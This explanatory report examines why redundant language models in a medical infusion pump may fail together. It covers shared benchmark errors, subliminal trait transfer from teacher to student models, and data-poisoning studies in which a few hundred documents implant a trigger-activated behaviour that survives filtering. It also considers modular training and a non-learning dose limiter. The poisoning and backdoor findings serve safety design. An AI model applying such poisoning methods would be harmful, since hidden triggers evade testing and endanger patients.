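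In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical estimate based on pairs of models had predicted 2.1 per cent. Since there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed 160 of more than 12,000 questions, but in some cases they agreed on an answer because the test was flawed. A developer who estimates β from a benchmark should check the official answers to the questions every model missed.

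### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and this text can pass on traits of the model that wrote it, even when it doesn't mention them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that introduced this idea. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student", which started from the same base model, on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls, although it had seen neither the instruction nor any mention of owls in its training data.

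The effect depended largely on the teacher and student sharing a base model. It almost disappeared when a student from the Qwen family learned from GPT-4o's numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Pushing a model's internal activity towards a trait made the model better at predicting text it had written under that trait's influence. The improvement was less reliable on another model's text. A student with the same base model as its teacher can therefore fit the teacher's numbers better by adopting the trait.

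Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a common way to train an adapter instead of the whole model. The team found transfer with adapters of some sizes but none when they retrained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the developer's prompt. In one test, wolves appeared in 50 per cent of a student's answers when the prompt matched the one used in training and in 13 per cent when there was no prompt, compared with 9 per cent before training.

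Feng and colleagues dispute that adapters are the cause. They tuned the training settings for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully retrained student. Full retraining needed far more data to pass on the trait. Other methods that keep a student close to its base model also strengthened the effect. This matters for the pump because its manufacturer would probably adapt a general-purpose model with a small adapter.

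Testing for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of five different models also acquired related traits, and a related trait often increased more than the teacher's own. But these experiments mostly measured preferences for animals, cities and colours. They show that a hidden path exists between a model and one trained on its output, but they don't measure how often a dangerous medical mistake would be passed on this way.

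### Documents that implant a behaviour

Someone can also deliberately put a common cause of errors into training data, an attack called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were no harder to poison, although they learned from more data. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

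In further tests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, including when the researchers adapted a finished model. Continued training on clean data gradually weakened an implanted behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, however, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of a subtler form of poisoning depended on the share of poisoned examples. This poisoning also passed between model families and survived every data filter they tried.

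Souly and colleagues did not test models in redundant pairs, but if two companies collected the same poisoned web pages, both of their models could learn the same hidden behaviour. Tests without the trigger would not reveal it, and β would be close to 1 whenever the trigger appeared. A simple program could probably detect gibberish and alert the nurse, but a wrong message that looked plausible would be much harder to catch.

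### Different data and different model families

The obvious remedy is to use models with less in common, but buying them from different companies doesn't guarantee this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base models and test against the same benchmarks.

The measured benefit of using models from different families varies. In Chen's tests on a mixture of subjects, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked models for rough numerical estimates, could not distinguish the correlation within families from the correlation between them. Using a different base model weakens the transfer of traits through numbers,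 but Draganov and colleagues' results show that it does not block every kind of hidden influence. None of these experiments changed only the training data, so they can't show how much different data would reduce common errors by itself.

A manufacturer would do better to measure two candidate models on the device's own task. Suppose each fails on 30 of 10,000 sets of patient notes. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same set an average of 30 × 30 / 10,000, or 0.09, times. If they failed together on 12 sets, β would be about 12/30, or 0.4. That overlap would be enough to reject independence, but the estimate of β would apply only to notes like those in the sample, not to poisoned triggers or planted instructions.

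### A checker that does not learn

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that the same attack or poisoned data may cause errors in every model in a group, because all of them are learned. The pump's dose limiter avoids this because it doesn't learn from data. If its code and its table of maximum doses come from independent sources, a mistake in the model's training data cannot change what the limiter does.

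The evidence for this separation comes from the design. The experiments with groups of models do not measure how often a language model and a conventional checker fail together. They may sometimes do so, since Knight and Leveson's results show that people who write conventional code can make the same mistakes as each other. If the manufacturer used a coding agent to write the limiter, the agent's model might share a misconception with the pump's model. Even a limiter that implemented its specification perfectly would enforce the wrong maximum if the specification were wrong.

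### Training data in separate modules

Developers can try to keep the effects of different data sets apart within one model instead of using separate models. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained on public data. Each owner of a private data set then trains an additional module, called an expert, without changing the public part or sharing the data. When the model is in use, a component called a router chooses which experts process each token.

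Removing an expert removes every weight that its owner's private data changed. When the researchers removed the expert for news, the model became worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. The evidence about removal is strong because it comes from both the model's design and the test scores.

The separation is weaker while the expert is in use. The researchers tried to recover 10,000 mathematical documents from the model with the maths expert present, and recovered 0.7 per cent of them. They recovered 0.1 per cent from a model that had never seen the documents, because some text is easy to predict. For private data, they recommend an additional training method that mathematically limits what the weights can reveal about it.

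Other methods separate data sets during the original training. A model learns by adjusting its weights according to a gradient, which indicates how to change each one to reduce the model's errors. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses labels on the data to limit which modules those adjustments can change. Removing a module then removes the ability it learned and preserves the other abilities. The resulting system nearly matched five separate models, each trained on filtered data.

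This depends on correct labels, and large data sets always contain some wrong ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a related method, selective gradient masking, which blocks adjustments outside a chosen set of weights. In an artificial data set with two languages, very little knowledge from unlabelled examples leaked into the weights meant to stay free of it. In a test on Wikipedia, masking removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering the data did. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) later used the method to make a model's knowledge of two subjects less entangled, which helps a developer who wants to remove one of them.

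These experiments show that developers can separate what a model learns from different data sets well enough to remove what it learned from one of them, but they do not test whether two modules make independent mistakes. FlexOlmo's experts all depend on the same public model, so an error or a poisoned document in the public data could affect them all.

The pump's manufacturer could put knowledge of children's doses in one module and adults' doses in another, and install only the relevant module on each ward's pumps. A mistake in the children's data would then not reach the adult wards, provided the labels were correct and the shared part of the model had not learned the same mistake. Using the two modules to check each other would be much harder to justify, because the manufacturer would still have to measure how often both were wrong at the same time.
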